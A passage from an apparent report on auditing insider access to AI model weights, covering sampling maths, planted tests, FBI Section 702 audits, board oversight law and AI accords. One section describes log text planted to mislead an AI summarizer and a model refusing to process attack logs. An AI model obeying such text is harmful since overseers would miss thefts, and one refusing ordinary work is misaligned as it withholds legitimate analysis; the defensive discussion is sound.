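Three of the 12 unexplained sessions also looked unusual. Without the entry for the 12 sessions, a reader might add 12 and 3 and conclude that 15 cases were open.

Each group should have a plain description and a list of its session numbers. A description might read "11 loads onto new machines in rack 40, after a delivery on 6 May; 11 explained". An investigator can open any of the 11 records and check whether the machine was part of the delivery.

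### How a summary can mislead

A summary can mislead most easily by leaving something out. If the laboratory reports "30 anomalies investigated, 27 explained" but omits that two of the ten places produced no usable logs, a reader may think the detector examined everything. A percentage can also hide open anomalies, just as the 99% match rate can hide unexplained sessions. The laboratory could accurately report that 99.99% of sessions were normal or explained while three anomalies were still open.

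Grouping can also hide a theft. Suppose one of the 11 loads in the rack 40 group had gone to a machine that wasn't in the delivery. A reviewer who checked only two or three loads before closing the group would probably miss that one. The reviewer should have a program compare every session in a group with the explanation before closing it.

A report that a check found nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's roadmap gives an example unrelated to security. The company used to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it sets for its Claude models. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing beyond what existing reviews had already caught, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. There may have been no conflicts to find, or the check may have been unable to detect them. To tell which, a reader needs to know how often the check catches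 known problems.

Changing a detector's threshold can create a trend in the number of alarms. Suppose the laboratory's detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of sessions in one quarter, producing 90 alarms. The laboratory then raised the threshold, and the next quarter produced 30. A chart would show a fall of two thirds, although the programs behaved as before. The laboratory may have a good reason to raise the threshold, such as a shortage of reviewers, but it should apply both thresholds to the new quarter's sessions and report both counts.

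A fixed number of alarms causes the opposite problem. A company using a system like Hopper chooses roughly how many of the ranked alarms to receive each day. The count then stays close to that number in both quiet and dangerous months, so it reflects the number of reviewers more than the amount of suspicious activity.

If an AI model writes the summary, it can introduce errors without making the prose read any worse. It might omit a session, invent an explanation or merge two unrelated cases. A model trained to refuse requests about hacking might also refuse to process a log that contains attack commands. If the model omitted 1 flagged session in 20, it would leave out one or two of the 30 flagged sessions in a typical quarter.

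A thief could also use the log to manipulate the model that summarizes it, for example by naming a job "routine conversion, already cleared by security". The model might repeat this claim as fact or treat it as an instruction, whereas a person would want to see the clearance. The laboratory should remove users' free text, or clearly mark it as unverified, before giving the log to the model.

Most of these errors are easy to catch if an ordinary program, rather than the model, calculates every figure in the summary and checks that each of the 30 flagged sessions appears in exactly one group. The model can then describe the groups, citing the session numbers behind each statement. A person should approve closing each case, particularly when the model is summarizing sessions that involve its own weights.

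## Sampled deep audits and planted tests

At the example laboratory, 29,580 of the quarter's access sessions matched an entry in the purpose register, and people looked closely at almost none of them. Some may have matched by mistake, for example because an entry was too broad or a job did more than its ticket described. A sampled deep audit is a full investigation of a few sessions, chosen at random or by risk, that lets the laboratory estimate how common such mistakes are.

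### Auditing one session

Suppose an auditor draws session 17,204, in which the conversion service read the main model at 11:10 p.m. on 21 May. The matching register entry lists the purpose as making a smaller version of the model that can run on cheaper serving machines. The audit would go as follows.

1. The auditor copies the session's log lines, tickets and network records before telling anyone about the draw, so that nobody can tidy them up first.
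2. Using the job number, the auditor finds the scheduler's record of who requested the job, what launched it and which machine ran it. The credential's serial number should also appear in the identity server's list.
3. The auditor reads the source code and configuration of the version that ran, looking for anything that sends data elsewhere, and notes who approved the latest changes.
4. The auditor retrieves the register entry as it stood on 21 May, and checks that someone other than its owner approved it and that the ticket is older than the session.
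5. The auditor traces where the weights went. The store's log should show 50,000 pieces, each read once. Network records show what the job's machine sent out, and the storage log shows who has read the smaller copy since.
6. The auditor interviews the entry's owner and the person who requested the job. They speak separately, and each explains why the company needed the conversion before seeing any of the records.

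In this invented case, the requester says the team planned to test the smaller version the next morning. The scheduler shows a test job loading it at 9 a.m., and no other program has read it since. The auditor concludes that the records support the stated purpose but can't rule out a hidden second one.

If nobody had used the smaller copy, the auditor would have checked whether the test had been cancelled, since legitimate projects sometimes are. A cancellation on 22 May would explain the unused copy, but one on 19 May would mean that the stated purpose had lapsed before the job ran, though the requester might not have heard about it.

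Some audits will end without an answer because a ticket is missing or an engineer has left. The laboratory should count those sessions as faults, because otherwise losing records would improve its results.

### How many sessions to audit

Suppose a share *p* of the matched sessions is faulty. A session drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below *p*, the laboratory needs a sample large enough that this probability is at most 5%. Solving for *n* gives

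*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − fault rate).

For a fault rate of 1%, the required sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 sessions. If 1% or more of the sessions were faulty, a sample of 299 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no faulty sessions.

| Fault rate to rule out | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
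| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of sessions, so a laboratory with 3 million sessions would also need 299 audits. If each audit takes four hours, that is 1,196 hours a quarter, which is full-time work for more than two people.

The result holds only if the auditor finds no faults. With one fault in 299 sessions, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate was below about 1.6%. It shouldn't keep drawing sessions until the figures look better, because that would invalidate the calculation.

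A clean sample can still miss a theft. If fewer than 1% of the 29,580 sessions are faulty, there could still be 295 faulty sessions, any of which could be a theft. If only one session was a theft, a sample of 299 has about a 1% chance of including it (299 divided by 29,580). To raise that chance to 95%, the laboratory would have to audit 95% of the sessions.

Sampling is much better at finding repeated misuse than a single theft. If an engineer misused the nightly evaluation job on all 90 nights, there would be about a 60% chance that the sample included at least one of those sessions. The laboratory should therefore use random audits to measure how well its controls work, and rely on blocking rules, limits on outgoing data and anomaly detection to catch a single theft.

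### Weighting the sample by risk

The laboratory can improve its chance of finding a theft by auditing more of the sessions in which theft would be easiest. Conversions are an obvious choice, because each one writes a second complete copy of the weights. Suppose the quarter's matched sessions include 60 conversions and the 900 sessions that sent weights to new machines. The laboratory could divide its 299 audits as follows.

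| Group | Matched sessions | Audits | Chance of auditing a given session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Other sessions with a new destination | 900 | 150 | 17% |
| All others | 28,620 | 89 | 0.3% |

A theft disguised as a conversion would now always be audited, whereas a simple random sample would include it about 1% of the time. But the laboratory would learn less about ordinary sessions. If the 89 audits in the last group found no faults, the laboratory could rule out only fault rates above about 3.3%. To rule out rates above 1% in that group too, it would need 299 audits there, bringing the total to 509.

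The laboratory also can't just add up the faults across groups. If the auditors found three faults among the 150 sampled sessions with new destinations and none elsewhere, the raw rate would be 1% (3 of 299). But those three represent about 18 faults among all 900 sessions with new destinations, or 0.06% of all matched sessions. The laboratory should report each group separately.

### Selection that nobody can predict

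A thief who knows which sessions the auditors will choose can use a different one. The laboratory should fix the list of sessions before the draw, so that nobody can remove one afterwards. Someone outside the audited teams should generate the random numbers. Drawing about 23 sessions a week would be better than drawing 299 at the end of the quarter, because the records would be fresher and every week would be sampled.

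Weighting by risk makes selection more predictable, because a thief can guess that auditors prefer conversions. Game theory offers a way to decide how heavily to weight. One model of how guards should divide their time among targets is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends this model by letting the defender also choose the punishment, and gives an efficient method for getting as close as desired to the best strategy.

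A simplified, invented example shows why the defender should randomise. An auditor has time to examine either a conversion or a serving load, and an insider could steal the weights during either. The insider values the copy from the conversion at 10 and the compressed copy from the serving load at 5. The penalty for getting caught is 5.

If the auditor always examines the conversion, the insider steals during the serving load and gains 5. If the auditor instead examines the conversion 60% of the time and the serving load 40% of the time, stealing during the conversion is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 on average, and stealing during the serving load is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, so the insider can average no more than 1. If the insider lost 10 instead of 5 when caught, both averages would be negative, and an insider who cared only about these payoffs wouldn't steal.

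Later papers model auditors more realistically. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each auditor can examine only some of the possible violations, as when managers audit only their own staff. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies the approach to databases that raise several types of alert. The company has a fixed budget, each type uses a different amount of it to investigate, and the number of alerts varies. Under the proposed policy, reviewers work through the types in a random order. If they always started with the most serious type, they could run out of time before reaching the last one, and an attacker could safely trigger it. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper therefore develops approximations and tests them on one synthetic and two real datasets.

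*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many potential violators with different motives and compares audit probabilities to road tolls. Raising the toll on one road sends some drivers to another. Similarly, auditing every conversion would make serving loads more attractive to a thief.

These models depend on estimates of how much a theft is worth to the thief and how much the thief fears punishment, and a laboratory can only guess at both. An employee working for a foreign government, for example, may not fear dismissal. Every group of sessions should therefore have some chance of an audit, including the 28,620 that look routine.

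### Planted tests

The sample-size formula assumes that auditors recognise every fault they examine. The laboratory can check this with a planted test, a harmless improper access staged without the reviewers' knowledge to see whether they notice it. For example, a tester could use an approved conversion to put an extra copy of the weights on a locked machine, then erase the copy.

A random sample would probably miss this session, so the tester has to slip it into the auditors' sample to test them. To test the alarms and the people who follow them up, the tester leaves the session in the ordinary log and waits to see whether they catch it.

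Suppose auditors catch 18 of 20 planted sessions. The best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, but with so few tests, the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, the auditors would still catch 18 or more about one time in 40. Catching all 20 would raise the lower limit only to about 83%. Catching 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 82% to 95%. But at 20 tests a quarter, 100 tests would take more than a year, and the staff and their methods might change in that time.

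The catch rate also affects what a clean sample shows. If auditors recognise 90% of faults, 299 clean audits rule out fault rates above about 1.1%, not 1%. At a 68% catch rate, the limit rises to about 1.5%.

An auditor who flags every session as suspicious would catch all 20 tests, so the laboratory also needs to count how many legitimate sessions the auditors wrongly flag. As with anomalies, it should record how long the auditors took to catch each test.

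Planted tests measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of theft that testers think of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the made-up projects in them have no related meetings or messages. Changing the testers each quarter would help with both problems.

A thief caught copying the weights could claim to be running a planted test, and a dishonest tester could use a test as cover for theft. Before each test, the tester should give someone outside the security team a sealed description of it, including the destination and the time. Any copying that doesn't match the description is then a real incident.

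### How the US government audits FBI searches

The US government has audited searches of a sensitive database in a similar way for years, and it publishes many of the results. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) receives part of this collection and sometimes searches it for "US persons", a legal category that includes Americans and some companies. An FBI employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and make the search no broader than necessary. The auditors therefore have to judge the purpose of a logged search.

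*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account. DOJ's National Security Division audits the FBI's searches from outside the bureau. It found no significant problems for several years, then a rising number of improper searches from about 2016. Later examples included searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI set up its own audit office in 2020.

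| Audit | Searches examined | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| FBI audit office, April 2020 to March 2021 | Sample of 2,159 | 82% |
| FBI audit office, July 2021 to March 2022 | Sample of 558 | 96% |
| NSD, searches labelled as involving US persons, April 2024 to April 2025 | All 9,089 | 98.6% |
| NSD, other searches across the FBI, May to June 2024 | Random sample of 498 | 99.2% |
| NSD, other searches in 18 field offices and one headquarters division, to January 2025 | 10,667 | 98.6% |

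Between the FBI office's two audits, the bureau stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, required a lawyer's approval for large batches and introduced new training. If both samples were random, the sampling error in each would be less than two percentage points either way, so the improvement would be too large to be chance, although we can't tell from the audits which change produced it. The audits' two percentages also cover searches of other surveillance data. They measure compliance only with the legal standard for a search, while NSD's figures include procedural faults too. By the legal standard alone, NSD's 98.6% for US-person searches would be 99.3%.

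A 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labelled as involving a US person. Of the 127 faulty searches that the department's National Security Division found, 68 failed the legal standard. Typing errors accounted for 37 of these. In another 13, the user had not narrowed the search properly, and in the remaining 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. A more recent official summary, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%.

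The random sample of 498 other searches contained four faults, which suggests a true fault rate between about 0.2% and 2%. Two of the four were searches for US persons that users had mislabelled. The reviews of field offices found another 64 such searches. An audit confined to searches with the US-person label would have missed all of them. The example laboratory has the same reason to sample sessions it classes as low risk, since some may be misclassified.

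Even an audit of every logged search can miss searches that were not logged. NSD has no direct access to the FBI's search systems and works from logs the FBI supplies. The inspector general found that a filtering tool in the main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track.

The schedule for sampling other searches may also be too predictable. NSD staff told the inspector general that they visited four large field offices every other year and planned to visit the rest every three or four years. An office that had just been reviewed could expect a long wait before the next one, although reviews covering the whole FBI reduce this problem.

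### How counting rules changed the FBI's figures

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches for US persons. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) uses years that run from December to November for the FBI. The FBI began removing duplicates with the 2022 figures, according to the report, so repeated searches for the same email address now count once. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives counts for 2021 and 2022 that apparently follow the new rule. The older counts come from a weaker source, Wikiwand's *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia page that cites an ODNI report.

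| Year ending in November | Duplicates included | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

Removing duplicates lowered the 2022 count by about 40%, but searches fell by at least 94% that year under either counting rule, so the change in counting can't explain the fall. ODNI's counts may not be directly comparable with NSD's 9,089 searches, which may include duplicates.

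Batch searches can instead inflate the count. A batch is a set of searches run at once under a single justification. If one of 50 terms in a batch relates to a US person, the FBI counts 50 US-person searches. This makes the count a poor measure of how many Americans the FBI searched for, but it ensures that the stricter rules apply to the whole batch.

Batches and careless users can also turn one mistake into many faults. One user ran 43 of the 149 faulty searches in the field-office reviews. If a wrong register entry at the example laboratory let a program load the model 50 times, reviewers should report both the 50 faulty sessions and the one mistaken decision, so that readers can see how often the program used the weights without overestimating how many people made mistakes.

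Some of the fall in searches may be a side effect of the audits. Several FBI employees told the inspector general that colleagues avoided searches because of the reviews that followed, and some called the penalties "FISA jail". FBI and NSD staff worried that agents might miss real threats. But the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it considered between June 2023 and November 2024. The example laboratory should make clear that an honest mistake won't end a career, or engineers may move their work to places the log doesn't cover.

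### Who should do the auditing

An auditor needs enough independence to report bad news, enough skill to understand the systems, and access that doesn't endanger the weights. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to staff such work. A company can set up an internal audit team, whose members report directly to the board and stay separate from the teams they examine. It can instead hire an outside firm, or share the work between the two.

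| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Can be strong, but outsiders may doubt it | Knows the systems, but may need to learn auditing | Low |
| Shared | Board's authority plus visible outside experts | Combines both kinds of knowledge | Medium, since the most sensitive material can stay with employees |
| External | Looks strong, but the firm may sell the company other services | Knows auditing, but knows less about the systems | High |

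Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. They also want a cooling-off period before employees audit controls they helped to design. They compare arrangements using professional standards and examples from other industries, but don't measure which arrangement finds more faults. One of their examples is the review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence, which protected that evidence but meant METR had to trust the answers.

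According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett argued in 2024 that internal audit could cover organisational risks that model tests leave out. He also warned that it could slow releases and would need rare technical skills, and that independence might be hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company.

The FBI's experience supports sharing audit work. The bureau's own auditors could collect approval forms and question employees quickly, but NSD staff thought they lacked the expertise to decide alone which faults to report to the court. The internal office also had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its staff that the office would move into another division and lose its senior leadership post, and its head resigned the next month. If the department had relied only on that office, the reorganisation could have weakened all its auditing. But having both groups review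 every US-person search duplicated work, and the Office of the Inspector General recommended making their roles more complementary.

At the example laboratory, auditors can do most of the work with logs, tickets, source code and network records, without access to the weights. These records are still sensitive because they show where copies of the weights are and which places produce no usable logs. Outsiders could receive the fixed list of sessions directly from the weight store, draw the sample and design the planted tests. Internal auditors would then recover the records and conduct the interviews. The outsiders could wait until the internal auditors had submitted their findings, then choose 20 of the 299 audits and repeat them on the laboratory's computers, without taking any records away.

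## What boards are obliged to oversee and what reaches them

The example laboratory's directors must make sure someone reports to them on how well the controls are working, and must respond when a report contains a warning. They don't have to look at any of the quarter's 29,880 access sessions themselves.

A board's duty of oversight depends on where the company is incorporated. Suppose the laboratory is a Delaware company, as many large US companies are, and has outside shareholders.

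### The duty to oversee in Delaware

A Caremark claim is a claim that directors failed to oversee their company, named after a 1996 case about Caremark International. Shareholders usually bring one after a disaster. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), a decision about the software company SolarWinds, describes two ways to win. Shareholders can show that the directors set up no system at all for reporting risks to the board, or that they had a system and consciously ignored it, for example by doing nothing about an obvious warning (a "red flag").

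In both cases the shareholders must prove bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. Carelessness is not enough, and most Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for it, even when it is gross.

Procedural rules make Caremark claims even harder to pursue. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, but the board normally decides whether the company sues. To proceed without the board's consent, shareholders must show at the start of the case, with specific facts, that at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, usually because the directors would probably be liable themselves. The court described Caremark claims as among the most difficult to get past that stage.

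### Blue Bell and the board that heard nothing

One Caremark claim that survived a motion to dismiss, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products led to widespread recalls in 2015 and were linked to three deaths. The lower court initially dismissed the case, reasoning that a Caremark claim requires that no monitoring existed, while the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's monitoring had worked.

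The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because the court was concerned with monitoring by the board. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for dealing with it, and no protocol for telling directors about problems. By the same reasoning, the example laboratory could have a purpose register, access rules and a team of auditors, and its directors could still be at fault if they had never arranged to hear about any of them.

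The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not find the directors liable. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* explains that the shareholder built the claim from the company's own books and records, which Delaware law lets shareholders ask to inspect. The laboratory's minutes should therefore record what the directors saw about weight security and what they asked for in response. If the minutes never mention the subject, a court may infer that the board never discussed it.

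### SolarWinds and the single briefing

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer systems. According to the shareholders' complaint, Russian hackers broke into the systems SolarWinds uses to build its software as early as January 2019. They hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. SolarWinds learned of the attack in December 2020, and its shares eventually lost almost 40% of their value.

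The complaint also described what the directors had heard. In February 2019, managers told one board committee that SolarWinds had so far been only a "target of opportunity" for cyberattacks and that staff had used the incident response process 94 times in 2018. The committee planned to discuss risk again in January of a later year, but nobody scheduled the discussion. A second committee also had responsibility for cybersecurity, and neither committee reported to the full board about it. The board did not discuss cybersecurity between October 2018, when the company listed its shares, and the discovery of the attack 26 months later.

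If the complaint's dates are right, the hackers were already inside when the committee heard its briefing. The managers may have believed everything they said, and the figure of 94 may have been accurate, but it included only the incidents that staff had noticed. The directors would have needed something like the results of planted tests to judge how many incidents staff had missed.

Other problems never reached the directors. The company used the password "solarwinds123" from 2017 until at least November 2019, when an outsider warned the technical staff. The court called the password "farcical". But the shareholders had not alleged that anyone told the directors about it, so the court held that the directors could not have acted in bad faith by leaving it in place.

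The court dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, the board had at least a minimal system for hearing about risks, and the directors had not ignored a sufficiently clear warning. The February briefing even counted in the directors' favour, because receiving it was an act of oversight.

This is a very low standard. About 22 months passed between the only briefing and the discovery of the attack. In that time, a thief could have sent out three compressed copies of the main model, even under the strictest limit on outgoing data considered for the example laboratory, 1 GB a day. The rule also partly protects directors who don't ask questions, since they can't ignore a warning they never receive. *Marchand* limits that protection, because directors who make no effort to have warnings reach them may be liable for that alone, but a board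 that arranges for thin, infrequent reports is still fairly safe from liability.

Courts set the standard so low because after a disaster everyone knows which risk mattered, but directors had to choose among many risks beforehand. The court regarded the amount a company spends on preventing crime as an ordinary business decision, which judges should be slow to second-guess.

### Does a theft of weights resemble Blue Bell or SolarWinds?

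The SolarWinds decision discusses several earlier cases, and a pattern emerges when they are set side by side.

| Company and year of decision | What went wrong | Law the company itself allegedly broke | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell, 2019 | Contaminated food | Food safety rules | Claim went ahead |
| Boeing, 2021 | Two fatal crashes | Aircraft safety rules | Claim went ahead |
| Marriott, 2021 | Hacker broke into its systems | None | Dismissed |
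| SolarWinds, 2022 | Hackers reached its customers | None | Dismissed |

A company whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime, as Marriott and SolarWinds were. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for online service providers, and the same is surely true of weight security for an AI developer. But the court left open whether directors can ever be liable for failing to oversee such a risk when the company has broken no law. The shareholders had cited cybersecurity guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange, but the court said neither document imposed binding rules on how to manage the risk.

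The decision also suggests which reports would oblige the laboratory's directors to act. The court did not treat general warnings about hackers as red flags, so a paper saying that foreign governments want to steal model weights would probably not be one either. A report that someone had copied the main model to a machine nobody could identify would be much closer to a red flag, because it calls for a decision. The quarter's 12 unexplained sessions fall between the two. The directors would not be at fault for hearing about such sessions once, but they might be if they heard about them every quarter and never asked for an explanation.

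### What Illinois will require from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies most of its duties to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

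The Act does not define "unreleased". If the word means weights the company has never published, it covers the example laboratory's serving copies, which account for most of its access sessions. If it means models the company has not yet launched, it may exclude those sessions.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. For directors, the larger effect may be on Caremark claims. Suppose the laboratory promises in its framework to keep usable logs from every place that holds readable weights. The directors learn that two of the ten places produce none, but they do nothing about it, and a thief then copies the model from one of the two. Shareholders could point to a law the company had broken, a warning the directors had ignored, and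 a connection between the warning and the theft. A Delaware court might still decide that the theft was too remote from anything the board did, but the claim would be considerably stronger than the one against SolarWinds.

The Act also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, including a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes this as the first such requirement in the United States, which means that California's frontier model law, SB 53, has no equivalent. The firm notes that SB 53 does let employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. New York's legislature passed a similar audit clause, but it was removed during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

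The centre also points out that auditors will check each company against its own standards. A company can therefore make its audit easier by promising less. If the laboratory promised only to "review access logs regularly", it could pass with 80% coverage, whereas an audit against a promise of full coverage would identify the two missing places. Directors who receive a clean audit report should read it alongside the framework to see how much the company promised.

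The Act requires the company to provide a redacted copy of the audit report for the public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but does not require it to give the report to its directors. The provision that names directors concerns whistleblowing. The company must give employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the Act, and must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee could use this route to tell the board about the two places without usable logs if the published framework had claimed that no such places existed.

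State authorities might never learn of a theft of weights. The Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Without such harm, even the theft of a whole model would not trigger the deadline.

The Act also prohibits a large developer from making false or materially misleading statements about how it carries out its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Publishing the laboratory's 99% match rate without mentioning known gaps in the logs could therefore break the Act, even though the figure is accurate.

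### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for board oversight more directly, but has not made it compulsory. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

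The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

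That last commitment goes well beyond what the Court of Chancery accepted from SolarWinds. Under the accord, the committee hears from people who don't run the controls, and it has to follow problems until they are solved, so a single briefing from management in two years would not be enough.

The accord may nevertheless do little for weight security. The controls it describes concern what models do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether they hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This wording would cover an AI agent that copied weights without permission but, at least on a plain reading, not an engineer who did the same. A committee could therefore receive every report the accord calls for and never see a figure about human access to the weights.

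Companies also have to work out the details themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

Since then, the government has added dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. Its members met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month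 before that meeting, so the first reports are likely to describe plans more than results.

The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply by following federal rules that its agency has designated as equivalent, but those rules must require independent audits, and the accord imposes no requirements.

### What Anthropic gives its board

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its safety roadmap and shares the full version with its board, its full-time employees and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that selects some of its directors. The redactions protect intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about current defences. Sharing the full version with employees is useful because one who knows that a goal is behind schedule can see what the board has been told about it.

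A roadmap sets out what a company intends to do, so directors would not learn from it how many accesses went unexplained last quarter or whether the logs covered every copy of the weights.

Directors would need to read even a report on progress against the roadmap carefully. One of Anthropic's goals is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Suppose the example laboratory had finished 36 of 40 improvements on a similar list. Its managers could accurately tell the board that the work was 90% complete. If one of the other four was logging transfers between machines' memories, the laboratory would still have no record of weights moving by this common route. The directors would learn more from a list of the four unfinished items than from the percentage.

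Anthropic's public list of changes to its roadmap helps directors see when a deadline has moved and why, which the current goals alone would not show. In May 2026, for example, the company moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had decided to concentrate on the broader list of improvements for the time being.

### A reporting line for the example laboratory

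The table shows who would receive four kinds of information about the laboratory if it were subject to the Illinois Act and had signed the accord.

| Information | Recipients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' reports of serious dangers or violations | Officers and directors, at least quarterly | Illinois Act |
| Yearly independent audit | State authorities and the public, with redactions | Illinois Act, from 2028 |
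| Findings of the internal team and the external auditor | Independent board committee | Accord, voluntary |
| The 12 unexplained sessions | Nobody in particular | None |

The laboratory therefore has to decide for itself how its directors will learn about the 12 sessions. It should make one board committee responsible for weight security and write this into the committee's charter, because splitting oversight of cybersecurity between two committees at SolarWinds left the full board uninformed. The committee would meet every quarter, and its chair would report to the full board after each meeting.

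The head of security would present the anomaly summary. The auditors would report their findings directly to the committee, without first seeking the head of security's approval, because some findings will concern that person's own work. For example, if an audit found that the head of security had approved a register entry that was far too broad, the committee should not have to rely on the head of security to mention it.

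Some warnings can't wait for a quarterly meeting, since a patient thief could steal a compressed copy of the model in 25 days. The laboratory needs a rule for when to call the committee's chair between meetings. If the rule covered every unexplained session, the chair would get about one call a week, most of them probably about careless experiments, and might soon stop paying attention. A narrower rule would require a call within a day when weights have reached a machine that nobody can identify, or when a place that holds weights has stopped producing usable logs. The other unexplained sessions could wait for the quarterly report, which would name the person investigating each one.

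## Which questions directors could answer

The committee responsible for weight security at the example laboratory meets four times a year and has other business at each meeting, so its members can't ask about everything in the logs. The logs also don't contain the answers to some of the questions they would most like to ask. A question belongs in the quarterly report if its terms and denominator are fixed, some of the evidence comes from outside the team under review, and a decision depends on the answer.

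### Fixed terms and a fixed denominator

Two honest managers could give different answers to "Are our weights secure?" and both be right by their own definitions. They should give the same answer to "How many of the ten places that hold readable copies produce usable logs?" once the laboratory has defined a place, a readable copy and a usable log. The total number of places, here ten, is the denominator.

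Managers who decide which assets count as critical can change the percentage that meets a security requirement. The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), published by the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, includes a sample target for boards that more than 98% of critical assets require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password). Suppose the laboratory has 200 critical assets and 190 of them, or 95%, meet the requirement. If managers reclassified seven of the other ten as non-critical, the figure would rise to 190 of 193, or 98.4%, and the laboratory would meet the target without changing how anybody logs in.

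A laboratory can change a fixed denominator that has gone out of date, as long as it tells the directors and gives both versions for a quarter, such as "8 of 10 on the old list, 9 of 12 on the new one". If it opens a new data centre, for example, it has more places to count, and keeping the old total would make the report wrong. Some important things can't be counted, such as whether engineers take the rules seriously. Directors should discuss those in meetings and be wary of anyone who offers a percentage for them.

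### Evidence from outside the team

Directors know mostly what managers tell them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been "consistently candid" with directors when it dismissed him in November 2023. The case shows how little a board can do once it stops believing what it hears, though it doesn't prove that Altman misled anyone, because people still dispute what happened. Honest managers can also be wrong. A head of security who thinks the reviewers are excellent has little reason to look for the thefts they miss.

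NACD recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which directors check what managers tell them against objective benchmarks and information from third parties. The outside evidence can be modest. For example, auditors could compare the laboratory's list of ten places with the finance department's record of the storage it has bought or rented. A storage system that appears on an invoice but not on the list would need an explanation. (This check would not reveal an extra copy on a machine the laboratory already knew about.)

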